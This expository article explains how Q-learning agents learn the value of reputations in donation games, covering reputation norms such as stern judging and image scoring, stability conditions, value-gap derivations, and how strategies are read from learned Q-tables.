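# Reinforcement learning agents in donation games with reputations

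## Donation games, reputations and the norms that assign them

In a donation game, one player, the donor, can pay a cost to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use it as a minimal model of helping a stranger. The donor has nothing to gain by helping in a single game. But when the members of a population play many games with changing partners and know one another's reputations, a donor who helps now may later receive help from somebody else who knows of it.

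Most of the theory about when reputations sustain cooperation comes from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population as agents copy them. Reinforcement learning agents are programs that instead learn from their own experience, trying actions and shifting towards those that have brought the highest rewards. In donation games they usually use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, presented their study as the first to join the two lines of research. They took the game, the rules for assigning reputations and the predictions about stable cooperation from the older theory, and tested whether learners would find that cooperation for themselves.

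### The game

A donor who cooperates incurs a cost c and gives the recipient a benefit b, with b > c > 0. If the donor defects, both get 0. With b = 5 and c = 1, a donation raises the pair's total payoff by 4, but the donor loses 1 while the recipient gains 5. Defection therefore dominates in a single round, because it gives the donor a higher payoff whoever the recipient is. Yet a population of defectors earns nothing, while agents who all donate, and who take both roles equally often, each gain b − c for every two turns.

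Theoretical work on reputations usually uses this one-sided game, and the learning agents in Smit and Santos's *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) play it too. Anastassacos and colleagues used a two-sided version in which both players decide simultaneously whether to donate to each other. Mutual cooperation then gives each player b − c and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone cooperator gets −c and the partner gets b. With the numbers above, the payoffs are 4, 0, −1 and 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here a player always gains exactly c by defecting, getting 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector.

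The two versions pose the same dilemma, but the rewards arrive at different times. In the one-sided game, donating brings an immediate loss, and any help it earns comes later, when the donor is a recipient. Smit and Santos thought this made learning slightly less consistent and otherwise changed little.

### Norms and strategies

In indirect reciprocity, a term coined by the biologist Richard Alexander, an agent helps others because the reputation it earns brings help from third parties. Unlike direct repayment, this doesn't require the same two agents to meet repeatedly. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced the setup that most later models follow, in which donors and recipients are paired at random and a recipient has almost no chance to repay its donor directly.

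In the simplest models, a reputation is a label with two values, good (1) or bad (0), and everyone sees the same label for a given agent. Smit and Santos suggest that labels could become public through gossip over an efficient network or through a central judge who broadcasts verdicts. The words "good" and "bad" are for the reader's convenience. Anastassacos and colleagues give neither value a meaning in advance, and their agents start without knowing which label is better to have.

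Interactions in such a population depend on two rules. A social norm, or norm, assigns the donor a new label after each interaction. A strategy picks the donor's action, given the labels that the donor sees. An agent can follow any strategy under any norm, because the norm determines only the agent's reputation afterwards. Anastassacos and colleagues call the strategy an "action rule", while Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, use "social norm" for the two rules together.

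A norm that labels the donor good or bad based on the donor's action and the recipient's label must cover four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such norms. Each can be written as four binary digits, where 1 means the donor is labelled good and 0 means bad. In order, the digits represent defecting against a bad recipient, defecting against a good recipient, cooperating with a bad recipient and cooperating with a good recipient. Stern judging, for example, is 1001, because it gives donors a good label for defecting against a bad recipient or cooperating with a good one, and a bad label otherwise.

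| Norm | Code | Defect against bad | Defect against good | Cooperate with bad | Cooperate with good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 1001 | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple standing | 1011 | good | bad | good | good |
| Image scoring | 0011 | bad | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | 0001 | bad | bad | bad | good |
| All-bad | 0000 | bad | bad | bad | bad |

Some authors read the code as a binary number, so that stern judging becomes norm 9 and simple standing norm 11. The two differ only in the digit for helping a bad partner, which simple standing labels good and stern judging labels bad. Image scoring does not depend on the partner's label. Under shunning, a donor paired with a bad partner is labelled bad whatever it does, which has large consequences when errors occur. The all-bad norm labels everyone bad, so reputations carry no information. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006)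 remarked in *Stern-Judging* that under stern judging every encounter offers exactly one good move and one bad one, and that a single good move is enough to restore a lost reputation.

A strategy that depends only on the partner's label has two entries, one for each label, so there are four such strategies. Always cooperate and always defect ignore the label. The discriminator cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. The mirror discriminator does the reverse; *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* calls it the antidiscriminator. If agents also look at their own label, there are 16 strategies, which Anastassacos and colleagues also write as four digits. Each digit gives the agent's action for one combination of its own label and its partner's, so the digits have a different meaning from those in the code for norms. The discriminator is 0101 and always defect is 0000.

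### Errors, and how many agents end up good

Nearly all these models include two kinds of error. In an execution error, an agent that means to cooperate defects instead, perhaps because it lacks resources. Smit and Santos follow the common practice of applying this error only to intended cooperation, so an agent that means to defect always does. In an assignment error, the observer gives the donor the opposite of the label the norm prescribes. Everybody then adopts the wrong label, because labels are public.

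Even small error rates matter a great deal, and one can see why by working out how many agents hold a good label when all of them are discriminators. Let g be that share. Each agent's label dates from its last turn as donor, when its partner was good with probability g and bad with probability 1 − g. Let a be the chance of coming out good after meeting a good partner, and d the chance after meeting a bad one. Once the share has settled down,

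g = g·a + (1 − g)·d, and so g = d / (1 − a + d).

Suppose that execution and assignment errors each occur 1% of the time. Under stern judging, a discriminator who tries to help a good partner is labelled good if the help goes through and the observer labels it correctly, or if the help fails and the observer also errs. This gives a = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802. A discriminator refuses to help a bad partner, which is good under stern judging, so only an assignment error can produce a bad label and d = 0.99. Therefore g = 0.99 / 1.0098, or about 0.98. Simple standing gives the same figure because it differs from stern judging only in how it labels help to bad partners, which discriminators never give.

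Under image scoring a is again 0.9802, but refusing a bad partner now earns a bad label, so an agent who refuses one is labelled good only by an observer's mistake, and d = 0.01. Then g = 0.01 / 0.0298, which is about 0.34. Shunning gives the same value for the same reason. Bad labels spread under both norms because a discriminator who meets a bad partner refuses, becomes bad, and is then a bad partner for someone else. Discriminators would help in about 97% of encounters under stern judging and in 33% under image scoring. If both error rates shrink together towards zero, the share of good agents under image scoring still only approaches one third. The problem disappears only when there are no errors at all, since then a = 1 and d = 0, and the population keeps whatever share of good agents it started with.

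The figure for image scoring depends somewhat on the one-way assumption. If agents who mean to defect also cooperate by accident 1% of the time, those accidents restore some good labels and g rises to 0.5. Under shunning, g stays at 0.34 because helping a bad partner does not count as good. Both figures fit the ranking that *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* draws from the wider literature, in which stern judging is first, simple standing is a close second, and neither shunning nor image scoring can generally support cooperation above 50%.

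### What makes a strategy stable

So far every agent has been a discriminator by assumption. To find out whether agents would remain discriminators, theorists test whether the strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can outperform it once everyone plays it. They let the labels settle, add a very few agents with another strategy and compare average payoffs.

Nowak and Sigmund first studied a richer form of image scoring. Each agent had a score that rose by one when it helped and fell by one when it refused. Each strategy was a threshold k, and an agent using it helped anyone whose score was at least k. One simulation had 100 agents and 125 donor–recipient interactions per generation, an average of 2.5 per agent, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations only k = 0 remained, the most discriminating of the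 cooperative strategies. In a simpler version with two labels, they showed that discriminators can hold out against defectors only if the probability of knowing a partner's label exceeds c/b.

When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation, however, cooperation did not last. Discriminators drove out defectors, unconditional cooperators then spread among the discriminators by chance, and defectors returned to exploit the unconditional cooperators, in an endless cycle. When only about ten agents observed each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, but 18% in groups of 100. Nowak and Sigmund also noticed a problem with image scoring that later critics emphasized, which is that a discriminator lowers its own score when it punishes a low scorer by refusing to help.

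In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd added errors to the model and concluded that image scoring could no longer sustain indirect reciprocity, but standing could. Standing norms excuse a refusal to donate if the partner deserved it.

Glynatsi and colleagues calculate how much more a good label is worth than a bad one over the long run. Suppose everyone else is a discriminator, and the norm looks only at the donor's action and the recipient's label. A good label then brings b each time its holder is a recipient, and it lasts until the holder's next turn as donor, when a new label replaces it. Since each turn is equally likely to be in either role, an agent has on average one turn as recipient before its next turn as donor, so a good label is worth exactly b more than a bad one. A donor should therefore help if the resulting increase in its chance of a good label, times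 b, exceeds c.

For the discriminator to be stable, helping must benefit the donor when the partner is good but not when the partner is bad. Under image scoring without errors, helping raises the chance of a good label from 0 to 1 in both cases. If b exceeds c, helping bad partners also benefits the donor, so an unconditional cooperator does better than the discriminators around it when some partners are bad. In Nowak and Sigmund's error-free model, a settled population of discriminators met no bad partners, so unconditional cooperators did equally well and could spread only by drift. Errors steadily produce bad labels, which gives unconditional cooperators an advantage.

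Stern judging and simple standing both pass the test. Helping a bad partner gives the donor a bad label under stern judging and doesn't affect the donor's label under simple standing, so the donor has no reason to help one under either norm. Glynatsi and colleagues derive the condition b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)] for both norms, where μ is the rate of assignment errors and e is the rate of execution errors. When both rates are 1%, the right-hand side is about 1.03, so the benefit need only be slightly larger than the cost. By this condition, cooperation at a ratio of 5 should be comfortably stable.

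The same test shows that discriminators are also stable under shunning, at the same threshold, because helping a good partner earns the good label and helping a bad one earns nothing. However, they help in only a third of encounters, so stability does not guarantee a high level of cooperation. The classic searches required both. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, required evolutionary stability and full cooperation in the absence of errors. They found that a norm must then make it good to help a good partner, bad to refuse a good partner and good to refuse a bad one. In the four-digit code, these requirements fix every digit except the third, which leaves 1001 and 1011.

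### The leading eight

A norm can also depend on the donor's previous label. It then covers eight cases instead of four, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible norms, each of which agents could combine with any of 16 strategies. In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) analysed the results of their 2004 search through all these norms. Only eight norms could maintain a stable strategy with a high level of cooperation when errors affected both actions and reports.

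These norms agree on five of the eight cases. Whatever the donor's previous label, a donor who helps a good partner is labelled good and one who refuses a good partner is labelled bad, which covers four cases. In the fifth, a good donor who refuses a bad partner stays good. In the other three cases (a good donor who helps a bad partner, and a bad donor who helps or refuses one), a norm can assign either label, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Ohtsuki and Iwasa described the keys to success as being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Apology means that an agent with a bad label can earn a good one by helping a good partner. Among the eight norms, only stern judging and simple standing ignore the donor's own label. Image scoring is not one of the eight.

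It is less settled which of these norms is best than which belong on the list. Pacheco and colleagues made norms compete by simulating 64 tribes of 64 agents, each tribe with one of the 256 norms. Agents copied the strategies of successful members of their own tribe, and occasional conflicts between tribes shifted the loser's norm towards the winner's. Across 500 runs at each value of b, stern judging emerged as the winning norm under every form of conflict tested. Stern judging does not use the donor's own label, although some of the available norms did.

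Cooperation is stable over the same range of conditions under stern judging as under simple standing, since the two norms share one threshold. Glynatsi and colleagues found that another of the eight norms, which they call staying, tolerates errors over the widest range. They suggest that stern judging succeeds in simulations because of the size of its penalty for leaving the discriminator strategy. With errors of 10%, they averaged the payoffs of all 15 alternative strategies and found a larger shortfall under stern judging than under simple standing, at both low and high cost.

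In a population of discriminators with b = 5, c = 1 and errors of 1%, a single unconditional cooperator loses about 0.02 per pair of turns under simple standing, because it occasionally donates to bad partners. Under stern judging it loses about 0.11, because those donations also deprive it of its good label and the help that label would have brought. Discrimination is formally stable under both norms, but the incentive to keep discriminating rather than cooperate unconditionally is nearly six times as strong under stern judging.

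Most of the theory behind these results assumes an infinite population, as Santos, Santos and Pacheco observed in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, whereas experiments with learners use tens or hundreds of agents. It also assumes that everyone agrees about each agent's reputation. When Ohtsuki and colleagues let agents keep private lists of reputations, each with its own errors, the disagreements could destroy indirect reciprocity, and cooperation was stable again only if the agents compared opinions often enough.

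### Defection remains stable under every norm

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that unconditional defection is evolutionarily stable under every norm they examined, including those that best support cooperation. If nobody helps anyone, a good reputation brings no benefit, so a lone agent who helps in order to earn one loses c and gets nothing in return.

Anastassacos and colleagues compare the resulting situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. There is a good equilibrium and a bad one, and an agent's better choice depends on what the others are doing. In a population of discriminators and defectors, if a share x of the others are discriminators, a good label is worth x·b, since only discriminators reward it. Ignoring errors, helping a good partner is therefore worthwhile only when x exceeds c/b. With b =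 5 and c = 1, more than a fifth of the others must already be discriminators before a self-interested agent has reason to become one. Evolutionary stability describes what happens once everybody plays a strategy, so it doesn't establish whether learners who start from scratch will ever reach that threshold.

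## How a Q-learning agent learns what a good reputation is worth

A Q-learning agent starts with a table of numbers and a rule for updating them after each game. Its strategy follows from those numbers instead of being fixed in advance like the strategies described above. The agent will reliably help a stranger only if the table entry for helping comes to include the value of a good label. Whether that happens depends on the norm, what the agent observes, and how it handles delayed rewards.

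### Q-learning

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Q-learning*, treats an agent's history as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The agent takes an action a in state s, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. In a donation game, the actions are to cooperate or defect, and the state consists of the labels the agent can see. The Q-table has one entry, Q(s, a), for each combination of state and action. It estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards.

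After each experience the agent adjusts the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards it. With an entry of 2, a target of 5 and an α of 0.1, the new entry is 2.3.

The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A reward one round away counts for γ times its size, and a reward two rounds away for γ² times its size. Only the immediate reward counts if γ = 0. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per round has a total value of 100.

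The update uses the highest entry for the next state as its estimate of all later reward. The effect of a late reward therefore spreads back through the table one state at a time, and an action's later consequences can change its entry only through the state that follows it.

An agent that always took the highest-valued action might never discover that another was better. Most of these agents therefore follow an ε-greedy rule, taking the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picking an action at random. With two actions, the agent picks the lower-valued one with probability ε/2. Anastassacos and colleagues set α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, and kept ε constant because the other agents' behaviour keeps changing. Each agent stored its experiences from one episode of 200 random encounters, learned from them, then replaced them with new ones so that it would not learn from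 outdated behaviour.

For any one learner, the other agents are part of the environment. Its Q-table therefore measures what actions are worth given how the others currently behave, and the entries can become wrong when that behavior changes.

### The delay between a donation and its return

The agent immediately counts the cost of a donation in its Q-value for cooperating. Any help that the donation earns comes in a later round, and the update rule doesn't guarantee that this benefit will be credited to the same Q-value.

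Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem. An action changes the actor's reputation, which changes how others treat it, which can change their reputations too, and these effects can branch further before any of them reaches the actor's own reward. They trained a single agent against a small population with fixed rules, in a version of the game where donors choose how much to give. Several standard learning methods that estimate values from sampled rewards ended up producing the same output whatever reputations they observed. Lin and colleagues' method builds models of the other agents and calculates how a small change in behaviour would propagate through those models. In the hardest setting, where the agent also had to learn what signals to send about others, it reached 99% of the full-cooperation payoff. The figure fell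 to 79% when no two agents could meet again, which left reputation as the only channel of influence.

Those learners used neural networks and continuous actions, so their failure doesn't show that a small Q-table must fail too. With two public labels and a norm that ignores the donor's old label, an agent's action sets its new label, which directly affects whether the next partner helps. Designs of learning agents differ in how they handle this link between an action and later help.

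### When the agent's own label is part of the state

Suppose the agent plays the two-sided game and sees both its own label and its partner's, and everyone else is a discriminator. For now, there are no errors and no exploration. The following derivation is calculated from the update rule and does not appear in Anastassacos and colleagues' paper.

In each round the agent receives b if its own label is good and nothing if it is bad. Its current label has no effect on its next one, because the norm looks only at its action and its partner's label. Having a good label rather than a bad one at the start of a round is therefore worth exactly b, one donation. The agent's action now determines its label in the next round, so the benefit is discounted once. Let p_C be the chance of a good label after cooperating and p_D the chance after defecting. The value gap between the two actions is

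Q(s, C) − Q(s, D) = −c + γb (p_C − p_D).

With a good partner under stern judging, p_C is 1 and p_D is 0. The gap is then γb − c, so cooperating is better whenever γb exceeds c. The evolutionary calculation in the previous section gave the same condition without γ, because it did not discount later payoffs.

The gap does not depend on the agent's own label, so an agent with a bad label has the same reason to help a good partner as one with a good label. The table must still include the agent's own label, because it distinguishes the next state after cooperating from the next state after defecting.

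With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the long-run value of cooperating in a population where everyone is good is 4 / 0.01 = 400. The value of defecting once and cooperating afterwards is 396.05. The difference of 3.95 is almost four times the cost of a donation, but only about 1% of either value the agent compares.

An agent has to learn these values by playing. Suppose its table is full of zeros, α is 0.01, and all its partners are discriminators with good labels. If it has a good label and helps, it receives 5 − 1 = 4 and the entry for cooperating rises to 0.04. If it defects, it receives 5 and the entry for defecting rises to 0.05. The table favours defection at first because the agent has not yet learned that a bad label is worse than a good one. Over more rounds, the entries for having a good label climb towards 5, while those for having a bad label stay near zero. The target for cooperating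 includes the value of having a good label next, while the target for defecting includes the value of having a bad one. If the agent updates every entry equally often, the target for cooperating overtakes the target for defecting after 23 updates, and the entry for cooperating overtakes the entry for defecting at the 45th. In practice this takes longer, since an ε-greedy agent tries the lower-valued action only occasionally. The partners also have to remain discriminators throughout.

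Errors and exploration reduce the gap a little. If the other agents explore at rate ε, they help a good partner with probability 1 − ε/2 and a bad one with probability ε/2, so a good label is worth (1 − ε)b instead of b. If the observer assigns the wrong label with probability χ, this benefit is also multiplied by 1 − 2χ. Anastassacos and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and χ = 0.001. With these rates, the gap towards a good partner is about 3.45 at b = 5 and c = 1.

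In the one-sided game, the benefit of a good label arrives after a random number of turns. An agent may be a recipient several times before it next acts as a donor, or not at all. If both roles are equally likely on each turn and the agent discounts once per turn, a good label is worth γb/(2 − γ) at the time of the donation. With γ = 0.99 this is 0.98b, almost the same as in the two-sided game. With γ = 0.5 it is a third of b, compared with half of b in the two-sided game.

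### When the agent sees only its partner's label

A simpler table has two states, one for a good partner and one for a bad partner. It can represent the discriminator strategy, but an agent using the standard update can't learn that strategy with it.

Consider the two parts of the target. The immediate reward includes whatever the partner gives, which depends on the label that the agent already has before it acts. Cooperating therefore changes the immediate reward by −c and nothing else. The next state is the next partner's label. That partner earned its label through its own last action, and random matching means that the agent's behaviour has no influence on whom it meets. The next state therefore has the same distribution after cooperating as after defecting, and its discounted value cancels out. As long as everyone's strategy stays fixed,

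Q(s, C) − Q(s, D) = −c

for both kinds of partner and under every norm. This too is a calculation, and a larger b or a γ closer to 1 would not change the result. The agent still receives more donations when it has a good label, but the update credits each of them to whatever action the agent takes in the round when it arrives. A method that added up the actual rewards from several rounds would pick up the missing γb even with this small table.

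Such an agent can still learn to cooperate for reasons unrelated to reputation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed two Q-learners in a donation game with no labels and no memory, where the gap is also −c. Mutual defection was the only ordinary equilibrium. But if exploration was below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.55 at b = 5 and c = 1, there was another resting point where the two actions had equal values and cooperation was the greedy action most of the time.

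This happens because agents update the action they are using much more often than the alternative. While both agents cooperate, the value of defecting changes slowly. When it exceeds the value of cooperating, both agents defect, the donations stop, and the value of defecting drops quickly. The value of cooperating has barely moved, so they return to cooperating. Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defection remains the better action throughout. The cooperation also requires high enough starting values. They derived the result for two learners with identical tables, so it does not carry over directly to a population with reputations. But it means that a high rate of cooperation is not enough to show that agents have learned what a reputation is worth.

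Anastassacos and colleagues describe the state in two ways. They introduce strategies in which an agent acts on its own reputation and its opponent's, but when they introduce Q-learning, they write that states correspond to the opponents' reputations. If the state contained only the opponent's reputation, no norm could have given their learners a lasting reason to cooperate. In their later experiments with seed agents, learners did converge on the discriminator, which fits better with a state that includes both reputations.

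### Crediting a donation to the last act as donor

Smit and Santos left the agent's own label out of the table and changed the update instead. Their agents see the partner's reputation and whether the partner is in their group. When an agent receives a donation, it credits the benefit to the table entry for its last action as a donor and the situation in which it took that action. When it receives nothing, it credits zero to that entry.

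Both kinds of update move the entry towards the payoff just received:

Donor: Q ← (1 − α)Q − αc if it cooperated, or (1 − α)Q if it defected.

Recipient: Q ← (1 − α)Q + αb if it received a donation, or (1 − α)Q if it did not.

Suppose α = 0.1, b = 10 and c = 1, and an agent's entry for helping a good partner starts at 0. When the agent helps, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1. If it then meets a donor who helps it because of its good label, the entry rises to 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.91, so one donation in return more than makes up for the loss. If the donor refuses, the entry becomes −0.09.

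Over many rounds, each entry settles around the average of the payoffs credited to it. If an agent is donor and recipient equally often, half of these payoffs come from each role on average. By calculation, among discriminators under stern judging, helping a good partner averages (−1 + 10)/2 = 4.5 and refusing one averages 0. Helping a bad partner averages −0.5, because it earns a bad label, while refusing one averages 5. In general, helping averages [b(p_C − p_D) − c]/2 more than refusing. The update has no discount factor, so the sign of this difference doesn't depend on one. This rule therefore has the same threshold as the evolutionary theory, which is b > c when there are no errors.

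The values keep fluctuating around these averages. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry at 4.5 rises to 5.05 if the agent receives a donation and falls to 3.95 if it makes one.

The rule depends on knowing how labels work. In Smit and Santos's model, a donor's new label depends on its latest action and its situation, including the recipient's label, but not on its own old label. An agent's latest action as donor is therefore the one responsible for how others treat it now. If the new label also depended on the old one, earlier actions would share the responsibility, and crediting only the latest action would miss part of the earlier ones' effect. The designer has thus already worked out which action to credit, but the agents still have to learn which actions lead to donations.

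Other designs avoid the delay by putting reputation into the reward. Ren, Li and Yao (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shape each agent's reward according to the reputation others assign to it. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their four nearest neighbours, and reputation determines how much weight they give to their neighbours' average payoff when they learn. If reputations in the neighbourhood are low, agents rely mainly on their own payoff. Cooperation in these models is harder to interpret as indirect reciprocity, because the designer has already written part of a reputation's value into the reward.

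### Value gaps under each norm

The formula for an agent that sees its own label gives a value gap for each norm. The table below lists these gaps, assuming that everyone else is a discriminator and that there are no errors or exploration. The numbers in brackets are for b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. A positive gap means cooperating is the better action.

| Norm | Value gap towards a good partner | Value gap towards a bad partner |
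|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | γb − c (3.95) | −γb − c (−5.95) |
| Simple standing | γb − c (3.95) | −c (−1) |
| Image scoring | γb − c (3.95) | γb − c (3.95) |
| Shunning | γb − c (3.95) | −c (−1) |
| All-bad | −c (−1) | −c (−1) |

Discriminators need a positive first gap and a negative second one, which stern judging, simple standing and shunning provide when γb exceeds c.

Stern judging gives an agent a stronger incentive to discriminate than simple standing does, which matters when the agent's estimates are imprecise. An agent that overestimates the value of helping a bad partner, relative to refusing, by 2 would start helping bad partners under simple standing but would still refuse under stern judging.

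Under image scoring, the difference in value between helping and refusing is the same for good and bad partners. A learner surrounded by discriminators therefore does best to help everyone if γb is greater than c, and nobody if it is less. Discriminating is never the uniquely best choice, whatever the value of γ, so the discriminator is not stable under image scoring once agents also learn how to treat bad partners.

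A population that had learned to help everyone would also be unstable. When everyone helps regardless of labels, a good label brings no extra benefit, so the gap falls to −c and each agent does better by defecting. Always defecting is therefore the only one of the four label-based strategies that is stable among these learners under image scoring.

This matches the older evolutionary results, and Lin and colleagues also describe image scoring as evolutionarily unstable. But the conclusion is specific to two labels. *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012) found conditions under which image scoring with three labels sustains cooperation.

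### The conditions derived by Geng and colleagues

Geng and colleagues generalize this kind of test. They start from a proposed set of greedy strategies, one for each agent, and calculate the Q-values that would result if everyone followed them. They call the strategies best-response consistent if the proposed action has strictly the highest value in every row of every Q-table.

They prove that a set of strategies that passes this test is stable under ε-greedy Q-learning when the learning rate is small. Small disturbances to the values do not change which action has the highest value, so the agents keep behaving the same way and each table returns to where it was. If the proposed action has a lower value than an alternative in any row, the values cannot settle at a point where those strategies are the only greedy ones. Strategies that pass the test are also stable under actor–critic learning,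 in which the agent keeps its action probabilities separately from its value estimates.

Geng and colleagues' criterion is stricter than a comparison of average payoffs, which misses differences between strategies in situations that never arise. It also considers the row for bad partners, however rarely an agent uses it, and an ε-greedy learner will eventually visit that row because exploration produces bad labels. But the criterion only establishes that the values return after a small disturbance. Always defecting also meets it, since everyone then faces a gap of −c.

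Geng and colleagues first applied the criterion to image scoring. Each agent sees its co-player's reputation with probability q and treats a co-player whose reputation it can't see as good. They found the discriminator stable if and only if

γq > c/b.

A bad label does harm only when somebody sees it, which happens with probability q. A good label is therefore worth qb, and the value gap towards a good partner is γbq − c. This gap is positive when γbq > c. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes bq > c, which Nowak and Sigmund found for discriminators to resist defectors.

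This is consistent with the calculation for image scoring above because the agents have different actions to choose from. In section 6 of their supplement, Geng and colleagues let agents choose between cooperating and defecting when they meet an apparently good partner, but allow only defection against a partner they know to be bad. They state this restriction and present the condition as one for stability within it. If the agents could also choose how to respond to bad partners, the same reasoning would give a value gap of γbq − c there too. Any γ and q that made helping good partners worthwhile would then also make helping bad ones worthwhile.

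Their analysis of direct reciprocity supports this reading. They test tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's previous move, with both actions available in every situation. It fails because a learner playing against it should always cooperate if γ is greater than c/b and always defect otherwise. The discriminator under image scoring has the same problem because it also rewards every act of help and punishes every refusal.

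The restriction has a further consequence once agents explore. An agent in this model gets a good label only by helping, and it helps only when its partner appears good. If g is the share of good agents, then in a large population of discriminators

g = (1 − ε/2)[1 − q(1 − g)].

The value of g, which is also the rate of cooperation, can be calculated from the rules of Geng and colleagues' model. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.9, the values they used at the end of their simulation, g is about 0.95. It falls to 0.67 at q = 0.99 and to zero at q = 1. As reputations become more visible, the condition γq > c/b becomes easier to satisfy, but cooperation falls because agents who recognize a bad partner refuse to help it and become bad themselves. Agents who fail to recognize a bad partner help it and so keep their good label.

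For the leading eight norms, Geng and colleagues removed the restriction and let agents choose either action in every situation. They assumed that agents always see each other's reputations and that exploration is close to zero. Under those conditions, each of the eight strategies is stable under its own norm if and only if

γ > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, this requires a discount factor above 0.2, and these experiments use 0.99 and 0.999.

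A single threshold covers all eight norms largely because of the cases on which they agree. When the partner is good, the gap is always γb − c. A good agent facing a bad partner keeps its label by refusing, so helping would cost c and gain nothing. In the remaining case, both agents are bad and the strategy depends on the norm. It prescribes cooperation if helping earns a good label and refusing earns a bad one, which again gives a gap of γb − c. Otherwise it prescribes defection, and the gap is negative for any γ.

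Geng and colleagues also proved that the Q-values change continuously as q approaches 1 from below. Since the gaps are nonzero at q = 1, they keep their signs when agents occasionally fail to see a reputation. The proof doesn't establish how often agents can fail before a gap changes sign.

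## Reading a strategy from a learned value table

A Q-table contains estimates of reward, so researchers have to infer an agent's strategy from them. They usually take the greedy strategy, which always chooses the highest-valued action, and count how many agents have each strategy. This is simple but discards most of the information in the table, including some that could help show whether the agent has learned what a reputation is worth.

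### From values to a named strategy

Each row of a Q-table covers one situation. The researcher compares the two values in the row and writes 1 if cooperating has the higher value or 0 if defecting does. The digits from the four rows form a binary number between 0 and 15 that identifies the strategy. Repeating this for every agent in every run gives the frequency of each strategy. Anastassacos and colleagues ran 10 agents 20 times for each setting, which gives 200 tables. Smit and Santos ran 50 agents 50 times for each norm, which gives 2,500.

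Anastassacos and colleagues encode each rule as four binary digits, with 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect. The first digit is the agent's action when both players have bad labels, the second when only the partner has a good label, the third when only the agent does, and the fourth when both do. The rule's number is these digits read in binary, so rule 5 (0101) is the discriminator, rule 0 is always defect and rule 15 is always cooperate.

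The values in this example are invented:

| Agent's label | Partner's label | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Value gap | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 12.1 | 16.8 | −4.7 | 0 |
| bad | good | 15.9 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 1 |
| good | bad | 20.4 | 20.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| good | good | 20.2 | 16.3 | 3.9 | 1 |

The digits are 0101, and 4 + 1 = 5, so this agent counts as a discriminator.

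The same number can stand for a different strategy in another paper. In Smit and Santos's code, which covers the partner's label and group, strategy 8 helps only good members of the agent's own group, strategy 2 helps only bad members of that group, and strategy 14 helps everyone except bad outsiders. The four digits therefore stand for good in-group, good out-group, bad in-group and bad out-group partners, in that order.

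| Strategy | Anastassacos and colleagues | Smit and Santos |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 (0000) | 0 (0000) |
| Discriminator | 5 (0101) | 12 (1100) |
| Mirror discriminator | 10 (1010) | 3 (0011) |
| Help the whole in-group and nobody else | not available | 10 (1010) |
| Always cooperate | 15 (1111) | 15 (1111) |

What an agent can observe and do also limits which strategies can be read from its table. A table that records only the partner's label has two rows. The 16-strategy code repeats the digits for those rows, so only rules 0, 5, 10 and 15 can occur. These are also the four rules that Anastassacos and colleagues discuss by number, so it is unclear from the numbers alone whether their agents also saw their own labels.

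In their image-scoring simulation, Geng and colleagues required agents to defect against partners known to be bad, so the first and third digits were always 0 and only four readings were possible. The agents moved from always defect to the discriminator, but they could not have become unconditional cooperators.

### Small gaps

Each digit records only the sign of a value gap, not its size. In the invented table, the gap for a good agent with a bad partner is only −0.5. If the value of cooperating in that case rose by 0.6, the code would become 0111, or rule 7, under which the agent helps everyone as long as its own label is good. The agent would then no longer count as a discriminator, even though its estimates had hardly changed.

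Changes of this size are common when the learning rate α is high. Even after an entry has settled around its average, it fluctuates with a standard deviation √(α/(2 − α)) times that of the payoffs credited to it. This factor is about 0.23 at the learning rate of 0.1 that Smit and Santos used, and about 0.07 at the 0.01 that Anastassacos and colleagues used.

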